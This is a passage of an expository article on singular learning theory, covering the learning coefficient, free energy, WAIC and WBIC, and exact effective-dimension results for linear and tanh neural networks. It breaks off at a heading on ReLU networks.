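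Another theorem in the paper concerns covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding generalisation error without Bayesian assumptions. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a set to a given accuracy. Muta and Imaizumi bound it near a global minimum by an expression with exponent 2λ and no explicit dependence on the parameter count. The bound holds only above a minimum error that depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The proof first obtains a bound whose exponent is the Hessian rank r, then replaces r with the larger number 2λ. The rank version is therefore at least as tight, and the theorem does not show that λ predicts anything here that the rank does not.

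The determinant of the Hessian affects the constant c but not the exponent, because the low-loss volume of a quadratic bowl in d dimensions is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H). The bowls x² + y² and 100x² + 100y² both have λ = 1, but the second has a hundredth of the low-loss area. Two regular minima of the same model always have the same λ, so only the determinant distinguishes them. At a degenerate minimum, an eigenvalue of zero makes the determinant zero and its logarithm infinite. Lau and colleagues note that earlier work nevertheless used log det H to measure the flatness of neural networks. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues helps if the degeneracy consists only of free parameters, but the result then depends on the choice of coordinates, as the values 4 and 200 on the curve ab = 1 show.

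David MacKay's effective number of parameters softens the count of eigenvalues. With hᵢ for the eigenvalues and α for a positive cut-off, it is

γ = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α)

A direction whose Hessian eigenvalue is much larger than α counts as nearly one parameter, and one whose eigenvalue is much smaller counts as nearly none. Each term is below one, so γ is at most the Hessian rank, and therefore at most 2λ. It comes close to 2λ when all nonzero eigenvalues are far above α and the other parameters are free. For the loss x²y², γ is zero at the origin for every α, so it fails to approximate 2λ there. γ also changes when the parameters are rescaled. With α = 4, it is 0.5 at the point (1, 1) of the curve ab = 1 and 0.98 at (10, 0.1), although the effective dimension is 1 at both.

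### VC dimension and learning capacity

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which a class of functions can assign every possible combination of two labels. For linear classifiers without an intercept, it equals the number of weights d. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for such classifiers, is regular if the inputs vary in all directions, so its effective dimension 2λ is also d. The two measures often differ for other models because the VC dimension describes a whole class of functions regardless of the data distribution, while the LLC, as Lau and colleagues emphasise, describes a specific solution within the class. For example, the network a·tanh(bx) has an effective dimension of 1 if the true function is zero and 2 if it is tanh(x), but the same VC dimension in both cases.

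The VC dimension can be infinite even when the effective dimension is 1. A textbook example is the class of functions sin(wx), which has a single parameter. Its VC dimension is infinite because the signs of these functions can produce any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen inputs. In a regression on sin(wx) with a nonzero true value of w, however, the loss near that value is an ordinary parabola, so the effective dimension is 1. The two differ because the VC dimension measures what the class could fit in the worst case, while λ measures how precisely the data must fix w near its true value.

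Learning capacity, by contrast, depends on the amount of data. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, derived it from an analogy with heat capacity, in which the number of examples n plays the part of inverse temperature. If U(n) is the expected loss on a new example after n examples, the learning capacity is

C(n) = −n² · dU/dn

For a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, U(n) is approximately L₀ + λ/n. Differentiating this gives C = λ in the limit of large n.

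With finite data, the capacity and the learning coefficient λ can differ widely. For one quadratic direction with curvature h and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/α, the marginal likelihood is a Gaussian integral, which gives the direction a capacity of ½·(nh/(nh + α))². If h is 10,000 times smaller than α, this capacity is 0.004 at n = 1,000 and 0.49 at n = 1,000,000. The direction contributes 1/2 to λ at every n, so λ fully counts a nearly flat direction even when there is too little data to constrain the parameter along it.

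Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated C(n) for real networks. For each of about fifteen sample sizes, they trained 100 networks on resampled data, measured the loss on held-out examples and fitted a smooth curve whose slope gives the capacity. The values for the largest samples, 50,000 images or two million words of text, are small compared with the number of weights:

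| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 (text) | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

Since C approaches λ, not 2λ, these numbers must be doubled before they are compared with a parameter count. Even doubled, they are less than 4% of the number of weights. Chen and colleagues present their procedure as a practical way to calculate the learning coefficient, but it is uncertain whether the capacity they measured equals λ. The equality holds for Bayesian prediction, and they trained their networks by stochastic gradient descent. The formula they fitted assumes a plateau at large n, but AllCNN and the LSTM had not levelled off at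 the largest sample size. A second estimate, which used a sampler instead of ordinary training, gave much higher capacities.

Chen and colleagues also compared learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that falls as n grows. Across sample sizes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for the fully connected network but 0.2 for LeNet, where it was not statistically significant. Calculating learning capacity requires only held-out losses, so they could also calculate it for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which the learning coefficient is not defined.

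## Free energy and the Bayesian form of Occam's razor

Watanabe calls the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood of n examples the free energy, Fₙ = −log Zₙ, a name from statistical physics. A model with a lower free energy gives the data a higher probability. Parameters whose excess loss K(w) is far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the marginal likelihood. By the volume law, the rest fill a volume of about n^(−λ), which adds a term λ log n to the free energy where BIC has (d/2) log n.

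The full formula, which Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states for regular and singular models alike, is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here w₀ is any parameter in the optimal set, and O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

### From the volume law to the formula

Write Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) for the excess training loss. Taking the constant Lₙ(w₀) out of the integral gives

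Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Suppose for the moment that Kₙ equals its expected value K and that the prior is flat. Grouping the parameters by their value t of K turns the integral into ∫ exp(−nt) V′(t) dt. The volume law gives V′(t) ≈ cλ · t^(λ−1) · (−log t)^(m−1) for small t, and the substitution s = nt then yields

cλ · n^(−λ) · ∫ exp(−s) · s^(λ−1) · (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds

Most of this integral comes from moderate values of s, where log n is much larger than log s, so the last factor is close to (log n)^(m−1) and the remaining integral is the constant Γ(λ), where Γ is the gamma function. The negative logarithm of the whole expression is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. For K = x²y², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the two terms that depend on n add up to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 at n = 10,000, compared with BIC's penalty of 9.2 for two parameters.

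The real training loss is noisy, and the derivation has to show that the noise adds only a bounded amount. Resolution of singularities makes this possible. In the new coordinates u, the excess loss K is the square of a product of powers, which Watanabe abbreviates as u^k, and the training loss satisfies

nKₙ = n(u^k)² − √n · u^k · ξₙ(u)

The random function ξₙ has mean zero and approaches a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of points become jointly Gaussian. The parameters that contribute most to the integral have n(u^k)² of order one, so √n · u^k is also of order one. The noise therefore multiplies the integral by a bounded random factor, which becomes a bounded additive term after taking the logarithm.

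*Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* gives a shorter argument for the average over data sets. Up to a constant, the average penalty lies between the noise-free penalties for n/2 and n examples. Halving n changes λ log n only by λ log 2, so the terms that grow with n are the same in both bounds.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n. BIC also uses the training loss at its minimum ŵ instead of at w₀. If the model contains the true distribution, this lowers nLₙ by d/2 on average, so the two formulas agree up to a bounded term. In a singular model, the same replacement can lower nLₙ by much more, and Watanabe advises against it.

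A few singular models allow an exact check, because their marginal likelihood has a closed form. Rao, in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, proves that BIC is off by (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order for such models, and confirms this numerically. One of the models describes data as combinations of vectors from a dictionary. Adding vectors that are already in the dictionary's span changes BIC but not the leading term of the marginal likelihood.

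### Assumptions behind the formula

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. The parameter space must be compact (bounded and including its boundary), and some optimal parameter must lie in its interior. The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters. A Gaussian prior on the weights violates the compactness condition because it allows arbitrarily large weights, but in experiments Watanabe treats it as if it were confined to a large bounded region.

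Another condition, called relatively finite variance, ensures that the noise fades as a parameter approaches the optimal set. Let p₀ be the distribution that the optimal parameters produce, and let f(x, w) = log p₀(x) − log p(x | w), so that the average of f is K(w). The condition is that the average of f² near the optimal set is at most a fixed multiple of K(w). It holds whenever the model contains the true distribution, and also when the optimal parameter is unique and the loss has a positive definite Hessian there.

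Outside these two cases, the free energy formula can fail. One example is a Gaussian in the plane with unit variance and mean (w, w²/2), when the true mean is (0, 1). The possible means form a parabola, and the points near its vertex are all almost equally far from (0, 1). The best parameter is w = 0, and the excess loss is w⁴/8, so the volume law gives λ = 1/4. But the loss on a single example contains a random term of size |w|. Summed over n examples, this noise is of order √n · |w|, while the total excess loss is nw⁴/8. The two balance when |w| is about n^(−1/6). Both are then of order n^(1/3), which grows faster than any multiple of log n, so the formula does not hold.

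The optimal parameters must also all produce the same distribution. If two different distributions fit the true distribution equally well, their total training losses differ by a random amount of order √n, which also grows faster than log n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) studies that case. The condition holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution, but no neural network contains the exact distribution of natural images or text.

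### How the prior can remove the advantage

The bound λ ≤ d/2 assumes a prior that is positive on the optimal set. A prior that vanishes at degenerate parameters can raise λ. The best-known example is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. It weights a region by how much the predictions vary within it, so a region where many parameters give the same predictions receives little probability.

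*Algebraic Information Geometry* proves that, under Jeffreys' prior, λ is at least d/2 in any model that contains the truth. With this prior, networks with one hidden layer have λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty has the same form as in BIC even where the Fisher matrix is degenerate.

The two-parameter network a·tanh(bx) shows how this happens. When the true function is zero, K is proportional to a²b² near the origin, and a flat prior gives λ = 1/2. Calculating the Fisher determinant gives a Jeffreys density proportional to |a| · |b|³ there, provided the inputs vary enough. The exponents h in the rule λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) are then 1 and 3 instead of 0 and 0. The ratios become (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b, so λ = 1, which is d/2.

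Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior to someone who believes one of the candidate models is true and wants to identify it, because a positive prior penalises an oversized singular model only lightly. A positive prior is better for prediction when no finite model is true, because its lighter penalty allows a larger model. Gaussian priors on network weights are positive everywhere, so they give the lighter penalty.

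### Competition between regions of parameter space

The marginal likelihood is an integral, so it splits into a sum over regions of parameter space. Each region has its own free energy, and its share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−Fₙ). If w* minimises the population loss in a region and λ* is the learning coefficient there, then to leading order

Fₙ(region) ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ* log n

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* describes this as a tradeoff between inaccuracy and complexity. If two regions contain the same best distribution, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of the more degenerate region grow as n to the power of the difference in λ. With a difference of 1/2, a hundred times as much data multiplies the odds by ten. If λ is also equal, the odds in favour of the region with the higher multiplicity m grow only as a power of log n.

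Regions with different losses behave in a more interesting way. Suppose that a simple region has a loss higher by 0.01 than a complex region, and a learning coefficient lower by 10. Ignoring noise and constants, its free energy exceeds that of the complex region by

0.01n − 10 log n

| n | Extra loss, 0.01n | Lower penalty, 10 log n | Difference | Posterior share of the simple region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
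| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | −59.1 | almost 100% |
| 8,500 | 85 | 90.5 | −5.5 | 99.6% |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | −1.0 | 74% |
| 9,500 | 95 | 91.6 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | 7.9 | 0.04% |

The two regions have equal posterior probability at n ≈ 9,118. With less data, nearly all the posterior probability is in the simple region, even though it fits worse, and with a little more data nearly all of it is in the complex region. About 520 additional examples shift the odds from ten to one in favour of the simple region to ten to one against it. A shift of the posterior from one region to another as the amount of data grows is called a Bayesian phase transition.

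The position of the transition is less certain than its sharpness suggests. Near the crossover, the free energy difference changes by only 0.0089 per example, so each unit of difference between the two omitted constants moves the crossover by about 110 examples. Noise in the training loss has a larger effect. If the problem is a regression with unit noise and the complex region contains the truth, a loss gap of 0.01 means the two sets of predictions differ by 0.02 in mean square. The total loss gap on 9,118 examples then has a standard deviation of about √(0.02 × 9,118), or 13.5, and a change of that size moves the crossover by roughly 1,500 examples in either direction.

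In a network, the natural candidates for such regions are solutions that use different numbers of hidden units. *Algebraic Information Geometry* considers a network with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units with biases, and a true function that the network cannot represent. Let E(k) be the excess loss of the best network that uses only k of its units. Apart from a bounded term, the average free energy above the truth's own is then at most the smallest value, over all k, of

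n·E(k) + λ(k) log n, where λ(k) = ½ [ k(M + N + 1) + (H − k)·min(M + 1, N) ]

With ten inputs, one output and twenty hidden units, a unit in use adds 6 to λ(k) and an idle unit adds 1/2. Bringing one more unit into use therefore raises λ(k) log n by 5.5 log n. At n = 1,000, the extra unit lowers the bound only if it reduces the loss by more than 0.038, while at n = 100,000 a reduction of 0.0007 is enough. The best k grows with the amount of data, which suggests a series of transitions in which the posterior moves to solutions with more active units. Since the result is only an upper bound, it does not prove that each transition occurs.

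The formula's assumptions may not hold when it is used in this way. A region with a higher loss cannot contain the true distribution, so relatively finite variance is no longer guaranteed if the region is also degenerate. And if a region's lowest loss is on its border, and the loss keeps decreasing into a neighbouring region, the learning coefficient of an interior minimum does not apply.

### Expected error on new data

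The free energy also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. The learner assigns the next example probability Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so free energy is the total loss of a learner who predicts the examples one at a time and updates after each. The expected loss on the next example is the average increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples. The term nLₙ(w₀) contributes the lowest possible loss L₀ to this increase, and λ log n contributes about λ/n.

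A bounded remainder could still change from one n to the next, so the free energy formula does not by itself prove the result. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the rigorous version, in which the generalisation error is the expected loss minus L₀:

expected Bayes generalisation error = λ/n + o(1/n)

The term o(1/n) becomes negligible relative to 1/n as n grows. If m is greater than 1, the error should be lower by about (m − 1)/(n log n). For λ = 1/2 and m = 2, this correction is still 22% of λ/n at n = 10,000.

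A regular model has an error of d/(2n), so a model with 1,000 parameters needs about 500,000 examples to reach an error of 0.001. A singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 50 needs 50,000.

Watanabe illustrated the theory with a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and no biases, which has 18 parameters. The true function needed only one hidden unit. He approximated the posterior by random sampling for each of 100 data sets of 200 examples. The average Bayes error was 0.0264, compared with 9/200 = 0.045 for a regular model with 18 parameters. He estimated λ at about 5.6. This estimate appears to come from the same measured errors, so it does not independently test the λ/n law. However, *Algebraic Information Geometry* bounds λ by a method that gives an upper limit of 6 when applied to a network without biases. Multiplying the measured error by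 200 gives 5.3, which is below this limit and well below 9.

### Singular fluctuation and WAIC

A learner that draws one parameter at random from the posterior and predicts with it alone does worse, on average, than one that averages its predictions over the posterior. Its expected error, called the Gibbs generalisation error, depends on another constant, the singular fluctuation ν. This constant is defined through V(n), the sum over the training examples of the posterior variance of log p(xᵢ | w). As n grows, the average of V(n) over training sets approaches 2ν.

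*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) proved relations among the Bayes and Gibbs errors on training and new data. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) lists the formulas used to calculate the following table. All errors are relative to the loss of the optimal parameters on the same data, so a negative training error means the learner fits the training data better than the optimal parameters do.

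| Error | Formula | 18 parameters and n = 200, if regular | With λ = 5.6 and ν = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, new data | λ/n | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| Bayes, training data | (λ − 2ν)/n | −0.045 | −0.051 |
| Gibbs, new data | (λ + ν)/n | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Gibbs, training data | (λ − ν)/n | 0 | −0.012 |

In a regular model that contains the truth, ν and λ both equal d/2, and a single posterior draw has twice the error of the averaged prediction. With Watanabe's estimates for the tanh network, the ratio is about 2.4. A low λ does not guarantee that a single draw predicts well, because ν can be larger than λ.

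The gap between the Bayes errors on new data and on training data is 2ν/n, and V(n) estimates 2ν from the training data alone. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, uses this to estimate the loss on new data:

WAIC = Bayes training loss + V(n)/n

Calculating WAIC requires neither λ nor the true distribution. Leave-one-out cross-validation, the classical alternative, predicts each example from all the others, so it needs n separate posteriors. Watanabe proved that the two estimates differ by an amount of order 1/n², whether the model is regular or singular. In the tanh experiment, WAIC averaged 0.0278 and an approximate form of cross-validation averaged 0.0298, both close to the true average of 0.0264.

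WAIC is less informative on individual data sets than these averages suggest. The Bayes error and the cross-validation error add up to 2λ/n, apart from a smaller random term. For a fixed model, the actual error is therefore unusually high on data sets where cross-validation gives an unusually low estimate. Across the 100 data sets, the correlation between the actual error and WAIC was −0.87.

A popular alternative, the deviance information criterion, failed in the same experiment, with an average of −35.1. It evaluates the network at the posterior mean of the parameters. In a singular model this mean can lie far from every good solution. For example, the parameters (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both make a·tanh(bx) equal to tanh(x), but their average is (0, 0), which gives the zero function. Bayesian prediction avoids this problem by averaging the networks' outputs rather than their parameters.

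### WBIC

Calculating the free energy directly takes a lot of computation, and the formula contains λ, m and Lₙ(w₀), which depend on the unknown true distribution. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, avoids these difficulties. It is the average of nLₙ(w) over a modified posterior in which an inverse temperature β = 1/log n multiplies the loss. At n = 500, β is 0.16, so the data have much less influence than in the ordinary posterior.

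The noise-free calculation explains this choice. When m = 1, the excess loss t has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−nβt) under the modified posterior. Its mean is λ/(nβ), so n times the excess loss averages λ/β, which equals λ log n when β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that, with real data, exactly one β between 0 and 1 makes the average equal to the free energy, and that this β multiplied by log n tends to 1. Watanabe's paper uses the name WBIC for this estimate, but *DSLT 2* uses it for the free energy formula itself.

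Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. For each of 100 data sets of 500 examples, he compared models of ranks 1 to 6, and WBIC was lowest at rank 3 every time. On average, WBIC was about 3,018 higher at rank 2 than at rank 3, because the rank-2 model could not fit the data, but only 6.8 higher at rank 4. BIC's penalty would have risen by 37 for the rank-4 model's twelve extra parameters. The gap of only 6.8 illustrates Watanabe's warning that a positive prior makes it harder to reject a model that is too large.

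Others have found that WBIC is biased. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) tested it on regular and singular models. WBIC generally performed adequately with informative priors, but it could systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially in small samples. The temperature is one source of error, since β = 1/log n is the right value only in the limit. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) identified a term of constant order that causes overestimation, and correcting for it reduced the bias in numerical experiments. An error of constant order matters little when free energies differ by thousands, but it could change which model is chosen when they differ by only a few units.

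### Maximum likelihood in singular models

Maximum likelihood selects the single parameter with the lowest training loss. In a regular model it has the same asymptotic error as Bayesian prediction, d/(2n). In a singular model its error is larger than that of Bayesian prediction, and can be much larger.

The difference follows from the expression for the training loss in resolved coordinates. With s = √n · u^k, the total excess training loss is s² − s·ξ(u). For a fixed position u on the optimal set, it is lowest at s = ξ(u)/2, where it equals −ξ(u)²/4. The total excess population loss there is s² = ξ(u)²/4, so the loss on new data rises by as much as the training loss falls. Maximum likelihood selects the position on the optimal set where the training loss falls most, so its error depends on the maximum of a random function. This maximum tends to be higher when the optimal set is larger and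 more varied. Watanabe also notes that the maximum likelihood estimate often diverges in singular models, and concludes that the method is not appropriate for them.

Suppose a network with ten inputs and one hidden unit computes f(x) = a·tanh(b·x), where b has ten entries, and the true function is zero. The network has eleven parameters, but keeping a small is enough to keep the loss low, so λ = 1/2 under a flat prior and the Bayes error is about 1/(2n). When the entries of b are small, the unit is approximately linear, so the network can also represent any small linear function of the ten inputs. Fitting ten linear coefficients to pure noise produces an error of 10/(2n). Maximum likelihood can choose among these functions and many nonlinear ones, so its expected error is at least ten times the Bayes error when n is large.

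The Bayesian learner does better because most of its posterior lies where a is close to zero and b can take almost any value. The outputs there are small and partly cancel when averaged. Ordinary training produces one network and does not average over a posterior, so the λ/n law does not directly give that network's error.

### Which Occam's razor the theory supports

The free energy formula implies a form of Occam's razor that favours parameters with a low λ. It applies within a single model, whereas BIC penalises every parameter setting of a model equally and can only compare models. It needs no separate assumption in favour of simplicity, because it results from integrating over a prior that is positive at the degenerate parameters. For large enough n, it decides only between regions with the same lowest loss, because n times any fixed difference in loss grows faster than log n.

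The learning coefficient λ depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, so it does not rank functions by themselves. For the zero function in the network a·tanh(bx), changing only the prior doubled λ. The derivation does not refer to the length of a function's description or to how simple the function looks to a person, so linking low λ to simplicity in either sense requires separate evidence.

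## Networks whose learning coefficient has been calculated

Mathematicians have calculated the learning coefficient exactly, or proved an upper bound on it, for a few kinds of network. The results are most complete for linear networks. Their units output weighted sums with no nonlinearity, so adding layers creates degeneracy without extending what the network can compute.

### A linear network with one hidden unit

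Take a network with M inputs, one hidden unit and N outputs. The hidden unit computes b·x from the input x, and the outputs are a(b·x), where b has M entries and a has N. The network has M + N parameters and computes the linear map with matrix abᵀ. If the inputs vary in all directions, K(a, b) lies between two positive multiples of

‖abᵀ − T‖²

where T is the matrix of the true map and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Constant factors do not change λ, so the input distribution has no further influence.

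Suppose first that the true map has rank one, T = a₀b₀ᵀ. The parameters (ca₀, b₀/c) give the same map for every nonzero c, so the optimal set is a smooth curve. A small step (δa, δb) away from (a₀, b₀) changes the matrix by δa·b₀ᵀ + a₀·δbᵀ to first order. This is zero only if δa = t·a₀ and δb = −t·b₀ for some number t, which is a step along the curve. The loss therefore rises quadratically in the other M + N − 1 directions, and

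λ = (M + N − 1)/2

If the true map is zero, the loss is proportional to |a|²·|b|². In spherical coordinates for a and for b, this is already a product of powers of the two lengths. The volume element contains the factors |a|^(N−1) and |b|^(M−1), so the rule λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) gives N/2 for a and M/2 for b. Hence

λ = min(M, N)/2

with multiplicity 2 if M = N. It is enough for the shorter of the two weight vectors to be close to zero, and the longer one can then take any value. With M = N = 10 the network has 20 parameters, and its effective dimension is 19 if the true map has rank one and 10 if it is zero.

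### Reduced-rank regression

With H hidden units instead of one, the model is reduced-rank regression. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published its learning coefficient in 2005. Let r be the rank of the true map, and let s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃ be the three surplus widths M − r, H − r and N − r in increasing order. Their result is

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + s₁s₂/2, if s₃ ≥ s₁ + s₂

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + [2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃) − s₁² − s₂² − s₃²]/8, otherwise

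In the second case, λ is 1/8 higher if s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is odd. The number r(M + N − r) is the dimension of the set of N × M matrices of rank r, so the first term comes from fitting the true map and the rest comes from the surplus. For the 26-parameter example of Muta and Imaizumi, the formula gives λ = 7, which agrees with the direct count.

If a network has ten inputs and ten outputs and the true map is zero, its effective dimension is 10 with one hidden unit, 75 with ten and 100 with twenty. Adding more hidden units doesn't increase it further. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 20,000 parameters but still an effective dimension of 100, the number of entries in a 10 × 10 matrix.

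The value of 75 comes from counting conditions on the weights. The map is a product AB of two 10 × 10 matrices. This product is zero if A has rank 5 and every column of B lies in the five-dimensional space that A sends to zero. A must satisfy 25 independent conditions to have rank 5, and each of the ten columns of B must satisfy five, which makes 75 in all. Setting either matrix to zero also makes the product zero, but it takes 100 conditions and so leaves the weights less freedom.

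### Deep linear networks

In 2024 Aoyagi found the learning coefficient of linear networks with any number of layers. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the formula and adds biases. For a network with L weight matrices, subtract r from each of the L + 1 layer widths, including input and output. Keep the ℓ + 1 smallest of these surplus widths, with ℓ chosen so that their sum S is at least ℓ times each width kept and less than ℓ times each width left out. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the kept widths and a the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. Then

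λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

and the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. If any layer has exactly r units, only the first term remains. Biases in all layers add just N/2 to λ, because together they only shift each output by a constant.

The following values are for networks in which every layer has ten units and no biases.

| Weight matrices L | Parameters | 2λ, true map zero | 2λ, true rank 5 | 2λ, true rank 10 |
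|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

Adding layers raises the parameter count but never the effective dimension. With ten matrices, each layer can lower the rank of the product by one. The first reduction takes one condition, the second takes two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. Further layers cannot lower this total, because each reduction must lower the rank by at least one. They only add choices of which layers make the reductions, which raises the multiplicity from 1 at L = 10 to 101 at L = 20.

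Aoyagi describes the decrease of λ with depth as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. All the networks in the table can compute the same maps, but the advantage of depth depends on the true map. If the true map has full rank, depth does not change λ. If the true map is zero, the Bayes error falls from 50/n with one matrix to 27.5/n with ten.

Linear models also allow a check at finite n. In Rao's benchmark (ICLR 2026 workshop), the effective dimension can be read from the slope of the exact log marginal likelihood plotted against log n. In rank-r regression, λ is r/2, where r is the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights. With a standard Gaussian prior, a direction of curvature h adds ½ log(1 + nh) to the free energy, and this term grows like ½ log n once n is well above 1/h. The loss in such a model is exactly quadratic, so the benchmark tests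 the effect of flat directions but not of crossings.

### Tanh networks with one hidden layer

A tanh network can use its nonlinearity to reduce λ much further. Consider one input, one output, H hidden units without biases, and a true function of zero. Expanding tanh in powers of its argument gives

f(x) = Σ aₕ tanh(bₕx) = x·Σ aₕbₕ − (x³/3)·Σ aₕbₕ³ + …

The loss stays below ε only if each of these sums is of order √ε or less. If all the bₕ are small, the sums with high powers are automatically small, and the aₕ need to be adjusted only to make the first few sums small.

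With H = 4, let each bₕ be at most ε^(1/6). This restricts the volume by a factor of ε^(4/6). The cubic sum is then of order √ε without further restriction. The linear sum needs one combination of the aₕ to be of order ε^(1/3), which restricts the volume by that factor again. The exponents add up to 1, so λ is at most 1 for a network with eight parameters. In fact it equals 1. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact value for every H:

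λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the whole part of √H

If the number of hidden units, H, is a perfect square, the learning coefficient is √H/2, and the effective dimension is twice that, or √H. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 parameters and an effective dimension of 10, and one with 10,000 hidden units has 20,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 100.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends this trade-off to any number of inputs and outputs and to other analytic activation functions. The paper assumes that the true function needs H* hidden units, that σ(0) = 0 for the activation function σ, and that certain functions of the input are linearly independent. It expresses the bound as a shopping problem:

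- The budget is M(H − H*), the number of input weights of the surplus units.
- The items are coefficients in the power series of the output. An item of degree s costs s, and there are N·C(s + M − 1, s) of them if σ has a term of degree s. Here C is the binomial coefficient.
- The buyer takes the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of the last one, and can buy at most N(H − H*) in total.

The effective dimension is then at most (M + N)H* plus the number of terms that fit within the limit, including any fraction of the last one. For tanh with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the terms have degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on. With 100 hidden units the limit is 100, which is the sum of the first ten degrees, so the bound is 10, and this is the exact value. The function eˣ − 1 has terms of every degree, so more of them fit within the same limit and the bound is about 13.6. For the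 swish function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose terms have degrees 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, the bound is 10.45.

When the true function needs at least one unit, a surplus unit can also copy the incoming weight of a unit in use instead of shrinking its own to zero. For example, in a network with two tanh units, one input and one output, where the true function needs one unit, shrinking the surplus unit's weights gives an effective dimension of 3, while copying gives 2.5. With one output, copying gives the lower value or a tie for up to nine surplus units, and shrinking gives the lower value beyond that.

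Kurumadani's bound agrees with earlier exact results for tanh networks with one input but can be loose for networks with more inputs. For the linear network with ten units in each layer and a true map of zero, the bound is 100 instead of 75, because the proof covers only typical settings of the input weights and so leaves out the low-rank arrangement that produced 75. For the 18-parameter tanh network in Watanabe's experiment, the bound is λ ≤ 6, the same as from the older method and slightly above his estimate of 5.6.

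### Training one layer or both

Some theories of very wide networks assume that the weights hardly move from their random starting values, so training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. Such a model has no singularities. Watanabe asks whether the difference between fixed and trained features disappears in wide networks. He compares two Bayesian learners with the same one-hidden-layer tanh network. One draws the input weights at random and learns only the output weights, while the other learns both.

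For every n and every true distribution, the learner that trains both layers has a free energy no higher than the average free energy with random, fixed input weights. This is because its marginal likelihood is the average, over those weights, of the marginal likelihoods with the weights fixed, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. A lower free energy at each n does not by itself imply a lower error, because the error depends on how fast the free energy grows with n.

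Watanabe also compares the errors of networks with fixed and trained features when the true function is zero. With fixed features, the model is regular and has HN parameters, so its error is HN/(2n). When both layers learn, any upper bound on λ, divided by n, is an upper bound on the error, apart from smaller terms. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, he gives an error of 500,000/n with fixed features and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones.

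The second number is doubtful. It comes from a formula for the limit of very large H, and 10,000 units are too few for that limit with 100 inputs. A function of 100 inputs can have 171,700 cubic terms, far more than the number of units, whereas the formula assumes that terms of much higher degree already matter. Evaluating Watanabe's general bound for these sizes gives about 170,000/n. Shrinking the million input weights to order n^(−1/6) contributes 1,000,000/6 to the numerator and makes the cubic terms negligible. Each of the 10,000 entries of the remaining linear map contributes 1/3. Kurumadani's rule gives the same total. These bounds imply that training both layers reduces the error by a factor of at least 2.9, but they do not imply a reduction by a factor of about 36.

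The advantage also depends on the number of outputs. With 100 inputs, 10,000 units and a single output, the direct calculation gives an upper bound of H/2, which equals the value for fixed features and so shows no advantage.

### ReLU networks larger than necessary

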